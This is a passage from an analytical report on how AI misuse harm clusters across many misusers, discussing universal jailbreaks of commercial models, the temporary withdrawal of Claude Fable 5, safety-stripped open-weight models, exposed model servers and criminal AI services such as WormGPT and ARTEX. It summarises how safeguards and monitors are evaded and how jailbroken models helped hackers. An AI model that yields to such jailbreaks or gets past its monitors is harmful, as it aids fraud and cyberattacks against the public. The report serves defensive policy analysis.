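The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tries combinations at random, and they vary by domain. In the cyber domain, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to find, according to FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Only the discoverer has to pay, because copying a jailbreak costs almost nothing. A lone fraudster might not spend $14,000 looking for one, but a thousand misusers splitting that cost would pay $14 each.

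Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can work better against well-protected models. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified in a sample, so the true counts may be higher. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help a criminal. And a jailbreak that meets the 75% threshold may still fail in a long attack. If each of 20 steps had an independent 75% chance of getting an answer, all 20 would succeed about 0.3% of the time, although real misusers can try again.

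All four companies have released newer models since July. The security company F5 scores models on its own index, where higher means more secure. In F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap*, Grok 4.5 had the lowest score in August at 45, down from 70 for Grok 4.3. The later Grok 4.7 High scores 93 on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 doesn't use FAR.AI's attacks, so these scores don't show how Grok 4.7 would have done in FAR.AI's test. But they suggest that safeguards can get much worse or much better from one release to the next, and each release changes the chances of success for every misuser who relies on that model. Newer models still have the problem. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found in December that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between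 AI Models*.

### What more determined testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute had much more success against GPT-5.6 Sol than FAR.AI did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and didn't appear to make the model less capable.

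The institute's testers had information that real attackers wouldn't have. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each message. FAR.AI tested what somebody with public methods and a small budget could find, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that few outsiders could discover a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but if one of them published it, many others could use it.

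In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried, but the time needed had risen from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Davies attributed the increase to companies' investment in safeguards and found only a weak link between the time needed and a model's capability. The investment is also uneven across types of misuse. On one model, finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A jailbreak may therefore serve many ordinary criminals without helping anybody make a pathogen.

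OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. With safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found initially let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so defenders can't count on a jailbreak to make the model less competent.

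A jailbreak is most dangerous if it gets past every safeguard. For biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its filters to "decorrelate our safeguards", so that an attack that defeats one may still fail against the other. Phishing defences needed the same separation between layers. The institute's universal jailbreaks were for cyberattacks, so they don't show whether the separate training works in biology.

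### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

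After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The White House sent Anthropic a letter at about 5:30 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls applied to foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including people using them to defend systems.

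Anthropic then tested whether Amazon's method had given access to anything new. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which later lifted the controls.

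Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

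If the tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have done little to make misusers succeed together, even if thousands had copied it, because anyone could already find those vulnerabilities with a model that was still on sale. Such a jailbreak would probably rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's severity framework, although Anthropic published the framework after the episode and had reason to emphasise capability gain.

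The government had some reason to be cautious, though. Establishing how narrow a jailbreak is takes time, and finding one within three days of a model's release is evidence that there are others.

### Steady access and sudden access

A sudden jailbreak of a much more capable model makes misusers' successes cluster, while a weakly protected model that is always available raises average harm without causing such clusters.

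These effects interact, because misusers gain less from a jailbreak if they already have a good substitute. Suppose that in one year in ten, a jailbreak of the best model gives each of 1,000 misusers a 10% chance of success. If their chance in other years is 1%, there are 100 successes in a jailbreak year and 10 in an ordinary one, for an average of 19. Now suppose that a weakly protected model raises their chance in ordinary years to 5%. A jailbreak year still has 100 successes, but an ordinary year now has 50. The correlation ρ falls from about 0.04 to about 0.004, while average harm almost triples, from 19 successes a year to 55.

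The substitute is better for some crimes than for others. F5 Labs reported that in August, Grok 4.5 scored 54% on its measure of general capability and Fable 5 scored 60%. A misuser who wanted everyday help would therefore gain little by jailbreaking Fable 5. The gap seems wider for hacking. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A universal jailbreak that gave Fable 5's users those abilities could cause a large cluster, but Anthropic knew of none when it restored access.

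Such gaps also close once weakly protected models can do what the jailbroken one did. A new jailbreak then adds little to what misusers can do, and harm that used to come in clusters becomes part of the yearly average.

### How quickly developers can repair a jailbreak

A fix on a developer's own servers reaches every user at once, without the slow patching that left computers open to WannaCry. OpenAI reports that it addressed everything four private testing organisations found in GPT-5.6 before launch. It also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the UK institute reported.

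But the institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. It also developed a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, in six hours. OpenAI responded with several updates, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

If new jailbreaks keep appearing, the speed of repair determines whether misusers have access in bursts or almost all the time. Suppose people discover 12 a year at random times, and each works for d years before the developer blocks it. The share of time when at least one works is then

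1 − e^(−12d).

That is about 6% if each jailbreak lasts two days, 37% if it lasts two weeks, and 95% if it lasts three months. Cutting the repair time from three months to two weeks would therefore prevent a lot of harm, but the remaining harm would vary more from week to week. Repair has to take much less than two weeks before both the average harm and its variation are low.

Copying also tends to make a jailbreak stop working sooner. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of reusing them word for word, because developers block exact versions that circulate widely. The more misusers share a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to notice it. Skilled misusers can adapt an old jailbreak, and others may pay somebody to keep one working.

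Account bans remove misusers one at a time, but a shared jailbreak can make them easier to find. If a thousand accounts send nearly the same text, discovering one lets the developer search for the rest. But a jailbreak that hides misuse from the monitoring system also hides the misuser. On difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring detected 94.8% of high-risk biological conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cyber ones. If it had an independent 80.6% chance of detecting each request, a misuser would get ten requests in a row past it less than once in ten million attempts. However, a jailbreak that fools the monitoring once will probably fool it again, so the true chance of getting all ten through could be far higher.

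### Reporting a jailbreak to every company it affects

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, misusers can keep using it until the last company blocks it. All the companies therefore need to hear about it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they often don't. Among leading developers, they found a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

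Even a company that accepts reports may make it harder to warn other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their programmes on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear whether someone who has signed one may tell a second company that its model has the same weakness. If the second company isn't told, misusers could switch to its model after the first company fixes its own.

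Some arrangements are better. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no such agreement and lets researchers inform other affected companies. The Frontier Model Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it.

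They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and allow limited time for repairs before publication. Software security has had a similar body since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a professional interest in outside testing, but the proposal addresses a real problem, because a single company has little reason to investigate whether a jailbreak also works on other companies' models. The clearinghouse would need very good security, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, and a leak could help thousands of misusers at once, much as the leak of EternalBlue did.

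None of this helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

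## Do misusers converge on the same open-weight models?

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can log their requests, block a jailbreak or ban an account. This should appeal to misusers, and forum data from the security company Bitsight suggest that criminals are moving towards open models. If most misusers choose the same few models, those models could be a shared cause of harm.

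### How one release becomes thousands of stripped models

Removing an open-weight model's refusals usually works. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 models with their refusals removed on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Small versions of these modified models sometimes complied as often as ones five times their size, so a misuser doesn't need an expensive computer to run a model that rarely refuses. Sokhansanj also cites a team that removed most of a large model's safeguards in 2024 for under $200.

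Some people publish stripped models, and a mostly separate group uploads copies compressed to run on ordinary laptops. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 stripped originals and 8,164 compressed copies on the model-hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies. After a free automated tool appeared in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that by May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

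Copies also spread to other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face and found that a third of them had reached five other platforms. The count includes some base models that never had safeguards.

These totals overstate the supply of separate criminal tools. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of others. Uploaders described 3,446 as suitable for sexual role-play and only 413 as suitable for offensive hacking. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify 1,643 applications built on stripped models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, and the others could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Nobody checked the accuracy of these classifications against human judgements.

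### How many families the stripped models come from

Researchers can usually trace a model's ancestry, because Hugging Face has a tag that records the parent model, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains. The regional and family shares that 10a Labs reports imply roughly these proportions:

| Base family | Developer | Share of stripped repositories | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 30% | 0.092 |
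| Llama | Meta | 30% | 0.088 |
| Gemma | Google | 10% | 0.009 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 9% | 0.007 |
| All others | Various | 22% | under 0.02 in total |

Adding the squared shares gives a concentration index of about 0.20, which is the chance that two repositories picked at random descend from the same family. Five families of equal size would give the same figure. An earlier collection, which Sokhansanj had gathered by September 2025, was more concentrated. Llama models made up 51% of its 8,608 repositories, and that share alone puts the index at 0.26 or higher, equivalent to fewer than four equal families. But Qwen's share of that collection rose from 17% before March 2025 to 32% afterwards, so stripped models seem to be getting more varied.

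The index measures shared ancestry among files, not harm or the number of misusers, and two descendants of one model may be good at different things. Downloads are a closer measure of use, and they are also concentrated. Five of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's collection had 61% of its 43 million recorded downloads. However, one person may download a model many times, and a single ordinary Qwen model had 38 million downloads.

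Evidence about actual services is scarcer. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used models without safeguards, mostly for sexual role-play. Eighteen used the same model, but 79% offered more than one model. According to 10a Labs, 30% of the applications in its sample use one family of models with their safeguards removed, mainly because a popular program for running models offers that family by default. People may therefore converge on a model because it is convenient, even if others are just as good.

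### What exposed servers can show

Some people leave the servers that run their models open to the internet, so outsiders can see which models they use. *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on, but owners can make it accessible to anyone on the internet.

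Thousands of people with no apparent connection had chosen much the same software for their exposed servers. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries. About 13% of them accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, and 36% appeared only once. SentinelLABS ranked the model families by observations, by servers and by days online, and Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 came first, second and third each time. One compression format appeared on 48% of the servers.

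Criminals could use these servers to write phishing emails while the owners paid for the electricity. Nearly half the servers were also set up to let a model run code or operate other software. The scans show what was exposed and how it was configured, but not who sent requests or why. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions for the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scans could detect only instructions that a server disclosed, but some of those owners may have just wanted the model to write violent fiction.

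A careful criminal would also keep their server closed, so the sample would miss them. The study is good evidence that people who run their own models converge on a few families, but much weaker evidence that criminals do.

SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in the most common format could expose many of these servers at once. The victims would be the servers' owners, just as WannaCry's victims were the owners of the unpatched Windows computers it infected. Attackers could exploit the flaw with or without AI.

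### A permanent rise, a surge and common limits

If the thousand misusers in the earlier example were divided equally among five tools that worked and failed at unrelated times, their effective number would be about 64, compared with 13 if they all shared one tool. But a downloaded model doesn't stop working. If a large group of misusers converges on one, its release changes their chances in three other ways.

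Releasing a stronger open-weight model permanently raises what misusers can do, and it may also cause a surge in harm while defenders are unprepared. Suppose fraudsters commit 100 thefts a week, and a new model raises this to 300. After eight weeks, defenders have adapted and thefts settle at 150. The permanent rise of 50 a week adds 2,600 thefts a year. The surge adds another 150 a week for eight weeks, or 1,200. The permanent rise does more damage, but a bank that can handle 200 thefts a week is overwhelmed only during the surge.

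There is little evidence for such surges. Sokhansanj found that growth in stripped models seemed to jump after major open-weight releases, but uploads don't measure crime. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications rose more gradually, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase started before the automated stripping tool appeared, and it coincided with improvements in the software for running models. If crime follows the same pattern, it will rise slowly after a release, without a sharp peak. A release might still draw many people's attention to misuse at the same time, even if most of them take months to act.

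People who use the same open-weight model also share its limits and errors. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. It also attacked a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, reaching step 17 on average and finishing in one of ten attempts.

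A thousand hackers who relied on Kimi K3 alone would tend to get stuck in similar places, and defenders could download the model to find out where. Nobody can update all the copies, so existing ones keep their weaknesses as well as their abilities. If a company trains a filter on phishing emails from one model stripped of its safeguards, that model stays the same, whereas a hosted model may start writing differently after its next update.

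Misusers can get around some of these limits by retraining a model, combining it with others or doing the hardest step themselves. Models adapted from a shared base also don't always fail on the same cases, as Bommasani and colleagues found with photographs of faces. Still, shared limits reduce harm for as long as they last. Of the three effects, only the surge makes harm cluster in time.

### Lag and competition

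A surge should be smaller if defenders have already seen what a new open-weight model can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

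The gap gives defenders time to use the closed models to find weaknesses first, but it only helps if they act in that time. NotPetya, for example, hit computers that had gone unpatched for more than 93 days. The gap would probably help a large bank much more than a school.

Competition between developers also tends to spread surges out. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline with four major releases from two Chinese model families between February and August 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the 1,200 thefts in the surge were split evenly across four separate eight-week periods instead of occurring in one, the worst week would have about 38 extra thefts instead of 150. The reduction would be smaller if one release were a much bigger advance than the others.

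None of these four models belongs to the families that dominate the counts of stripped models. Those counts mostly reflect what people can run cheaply. Of the repositories that 10a Labs studied, 41% hold models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. A fraudster who needs persuasive emails and a gang looking for new software flaws may therefore choose different models, which would make their successes less correlated than the index suggests.

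### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also try to make a model less useful for crime before they publish it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot then tested whether the model could find and exploit recently discovered flaws in software such as Linux. The filtered version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* (in Russian).

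Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on this test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the published version kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary coding skill. Removing data might work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts. Misusers could also switch to a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, and this limits what one developer's precautions can achieve.

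Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro looks acceptable by that standard. The model scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws that the British and American institutes had used, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

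However, OpenAI can keep safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, while anyone with enough skill and computing power can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. For misuse, it matters more how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with the open-weight models people already had. One of these, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3.1 Pro probably did extend what misusers could do without supervision, even though it fell well short of the best closed model. A step this large could cause a surge.

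Kimi K3.1 Pro's size limits how many people can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which IT之家 estimates would take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. A single consumer graphics card holds far less than that. A rich gang could assemble or rent the necessary machines, but a bored seventeen-year-old probably couldn't.

### What can still be done after release

The UK institute calls the misuse risk from open models "persistent and irreversible". Deleting a stripped model from a website stops some new users from finding it but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. One account that had uploaded 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and the company says copies of the models still circulate.

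Hosting sites have some influence over future supply because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. More than a thousand accounts produced the originals, so acting against those three would disrupt distribution more than acting against three typical producers. But other people could take over the work, and some of these accounts also convert many ordinary models for lawful users.

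Being unable to withdraw a release does the most harm when nobody knows in advance how much the model will help misusers. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 while it investigated a jailbreak, but a developer can't suspend a model that people have already downloaded. As in the earlier case of a fixed but unknown p, a single bad year might be enough to reveal the mistake, but the developer couldn't reverse the release.

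The largest open-weight models leave one more point of control, the owner of the machines they run on. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can shut down a customer's server, but nobody has similar power over a computer in someone's home. A misuser who can't run a large model at home has to rent machines from a cloud company or buy access from another criminal who already has them.

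## Do criminal AI services tie their customers together?

A criminal AI service is a tool or subscription that gives many paying customers AI help with crime. If a thousand fraudsters used one service, any improvement by the seller would help them all, and a police raid on the seller's servers would stop them all at once. But sellers assemble most services from parts that other people supply. Customers who can quickly replace a failed part are less closely tied together than one would expect from their sharing a seller.

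### The chain from model to buyer

The longest supply chains start with access to a model, either stolen or bought from a reseller. A wrapper, meaning software that passes requests to someone else's model, adds a jailbreak. An agent with attack tools carries out the tasks, and a seller packages everything for customers. Many services skip some of these steps.

Whether a link ties customers together depends mostly on how many suppliers it has and how fast customers can switch between them. Suppose each supplier is down in 10% of weeks, independently of the others. With one supplier, all the customers stop in 10% of weeks, but with three suppliers and instant switching, they stop only when all three are down, which happens in 0.1% of weeks.

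| Link | Suppliers | If one supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Thousands of stolen keys and many resellers, but few developers of leading models | A revoked key stops its users until they find another; a change to the model affects every key |
| Wrapper with a jailbreak | Several brands, some built on the same models | Customers lose answers until the seller repairs the jailbreak |
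| Agent with attack tools | At least five free frameworks, plus paid tools | Copies that people already have keep working |
| Seller | Several, with no reliable count | Customers lose updates and support, and a leak may expose them |

Google's security researchers consider the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for criminals, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Stealing access removes most of that cost. The researchers found one server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys (codes that let software use a model on somebody's account). Malware that collects saved logins from infected computers makes the trade in stolen secrets possible, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

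A stolen key may not last long. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports a case, described by Google in November, in which a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. But replacements are cheap, with underground shops reselling access to leading and jailbroken models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words).

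Revoking a stolen key stops only the people using it. But thousands of keys give access to the same few models, so if Anthropic strengthens Claude's safeguards, everyone with a stolen Claude key faces the change on the same day. Counting keys would therefore make these misusers look more independent than they are.

Customers of MONST3R-AI, an autonomous hacking tool sold in a restricted criminal forum, share a control panel but supply their own stolen API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, each buyer pastes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys into the panel, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller hosts no model. A revoked key would interrupt one buyer's work, while a fault in the panel could affect every buyer. The seller claims that the tool produced 1,072 findings across 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight,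 which tracked the tool, could not verify this.

Some attackers' software finds its own access to AI models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec captured the instructions for one such agent with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent takes over exposed models and uses them to plan and run break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Its instructions defined about 74 tools, including ones for stealing databases and for controlling hijacked computers.

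An agent like this depends very little on any one supplier, because it can move to another exposed model when an owner secures the one it is using. But it uses the same jailbreak on every model. A developer that learned to recognise the jailbreak could block it on all its customers' accounts at once, although the agent could still use models on private servers.

The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Stealing AI access is evidently popular, but the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one operator can use many addresses.

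### Brands and the models behind them

Several brands may depend on one model. Google reported that Xanthorox, a service whose seller claimed it had an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models and open software. Oleg Skulkin of the Russian security company Bi.Zone says that a seller's "own" model is usually a modified open one, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), a report on ordinary models sold as hacking software. The seller of another service, MessiahGPT, claims to have trained a model from scratch. The security company Trellix found no way to confirm this, according to @IT's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？*.

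If two criminal AI services use the same commercial model, one change by its developer can disrupt both. A developer can't take an open-weight model away from a service that has already downloaded it, but the service's customers can still lose access if the seller shuts down.

WormGPT is probably the best-known brand, but the name doesn't reliably identify a product. CNews reports that the security company Positive Technologies found one WormGPT service running on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Lin and colleagues found forum listings for a WormGPT whose sellers claimed to use an older model, GPT-J-6B. Positive Technologies counted just over 4,000 accounts on the service it examined, only about 200 of them with paid subscriptions. The company could not confirm the service's advertised ability to write viruses that change their own code to avoid detection.

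A WormGPT breach in 2026 exposed far more people, leaking the emails, payment information and subscription records of over 19,000 users, according to AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools*. The two counts may cover different services with the same name, or the larger one may consist mostly of people who registered and never paid. Either way, a single failure affected all these users at once. Police with the database could look for thousands of them together, whereas people who run their own models are not on any such list.

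One person can also build a service quite quickly. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) traces a product called AI Pentest Checker to a Russian-speaking forum member known as Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a guide to defeating Claude's safeguards and pointed readers to a reseller of $4 API keys. In June, Trim returned with the product, which combines Claude Opus 4.8, the open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 other scanning tools. It is supposed to produce a full report on a website in under ten minutes, but Maor describes no independent test. Trim offered free keys to the first fifty testers, and nobody has published a count of actual customers.

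Everyone who uses AI Pentest Checker depends on Trim. Trim depends less on Claude, because the March guide listed several other models to try when Claude refused. If Trim were blocked from using Claude, the service might get worse for all its customers, but it could continue. A customer who lost Trim could still get the scanning tools, several of which legitimate security testers commonly use.

### Free tools with many users

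Some of the tools that most worry investigators are free. Sabin (2026) describes two of them, ARTEX and Cairn, in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, an Axios report of 18 November. Both coordinate teams of AI agents that plan an attack, look for weaknesses, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for testing systems with their owners' permission.

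By November, several apparently separate groups had used ARTEX for crime or espionage. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four cases:

- Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, tried to get into more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems through a backup service they all used.
- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, went after more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.
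- A Chinese-speaking attacker targeted three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- A South Korean gang attacked more than 90 organisations and stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. Police arrested seven suspects.

This resembles the spread of EternalBlue in 2017, except that a patch could close the one flaw EternalBlue exploited. ARTEX looks for any weakness in a target, such as a poor password on an old supplier website, so no single fix would stop its users. Their success also depends more on their individual targets, so it is less correlated than it would be if they all used the same exploit.

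ARTEX users tend to share a model as well as a tool. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect one, such as Claude, GPT, Grok or Kimi. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI analysed attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models dominated. But users can easily switch models, and some attackers already combine them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attacker who targeted South Korean banks mainly used DeepSeek, along with Claude Code and Grok.

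ARTEX could have caused a surge, a permanent rise, or both. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that firms that help hacking victims were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. His account fits a surge after ARTEX's release and the start of a permanent rise equally well. It also covers all kinds of attacks, including those that didn't use AI.

Users of a shared tool can fail together if defenders learn to recognise it. Google says that ARTEX and similar frameworks currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in victims' systems. It has already deployed detection rules for ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. One rule could expose a spy and a bank thief at the same time, even if both still had access to the tool. Altered versions may weaken this tie, because a rule written for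 the original might miss some of them. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers have already used AntiFox, which another developer built from an early version of ARTEX.

### What criminals discuss and what they use

Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security reports that talk of jailbreaks grew by roughly three quarters, and mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%. Because AI-related discussion overall grew by 45%, the branded chatbots' share of it fell by more than a third.

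These figures measure how often topics are mentioned, which can change without any change in crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, for example, probably in part because of takedowns and moves to closed channels. Talk of jailbreaks could grow because they are becoming harder to find. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of cybercrime forums, describes widespread frustration since late 2024, with jailbreaks usually working for only a few days or a week. Its findings about the brands do agree with Bitsight's, though. In its data, talk of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced it.

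Logs from attackers' own computers are more direct evidence of how they use AI. Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that most of these hackers got the models to comply without a sophisticated jailbreak. If so, many misusers have little reason to pay for a criminal wrapper around these models. One hacker whose model refused switched to an uncensored one, which did the task.

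The logs also suggest that hackers of all skill levels rely mostly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). That seems to conflict with the FBI's finding about DeepSeek, but the way each sample was selected made its result more likely. Talos looked at logs from programs that mainly use commercial models, and the FBI looked at people who had installed ARTEX. Neither group is a representative sample of misusers, and someone who sends phishing emails from a phone might appear in neither.

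Misusers who use several AI suppliers are less affected when any one of them fails. The hackers who stole about 195 million identities from Mexican government systems used Claude for much of the work and turned to ChatGPT when they had problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI later banned the accounts involved. If only one company had acted, the group could have kept using the other's model, though perhaps less effectively, since OpenAI says its models refused some of the requests.

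People who use the same tools also differ in skill. Biasini and colleagues found that novices could create malicious programs with AI but struggled to improve them, whereas experts built sophisticated ones. Two customers of one service may therefore gain very different amounts from the same improvement.

### How much one service can matter

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted attacks any one service or tool accounts for. Published figures count accounts, forum posts or exposed control panels, which can't be reliably converted into numbers of attacks. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that the security company NorForge identified more than 20 exposed Cairn panels as probably malicious, but one panel might serve a beginner who achieves nothing or a group that attacks hundreds of companies.

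The share matters a great deal, because the number of pairs of customers grows roughly with the square of a service's size. Suppose there are 10,000 misusers with the same average chance of success, and 200 of them subscribe to one service. Any two subscribers have a correlation of 0.074, as in the earlier example of a shared tool, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The service multiplies the variance of total harm by

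1 + (200 × 199 × 0.074) / 10,000, or about 1.3.

If 5,000 of the misusers used the service, the multiplier would be about 186. Under these assumptions, a service like WormGPT with 200 paying customers would hardly affect the total, but a free tool that half of all misusers relied on could dominate the total if the tool worked much better at some times than at others.

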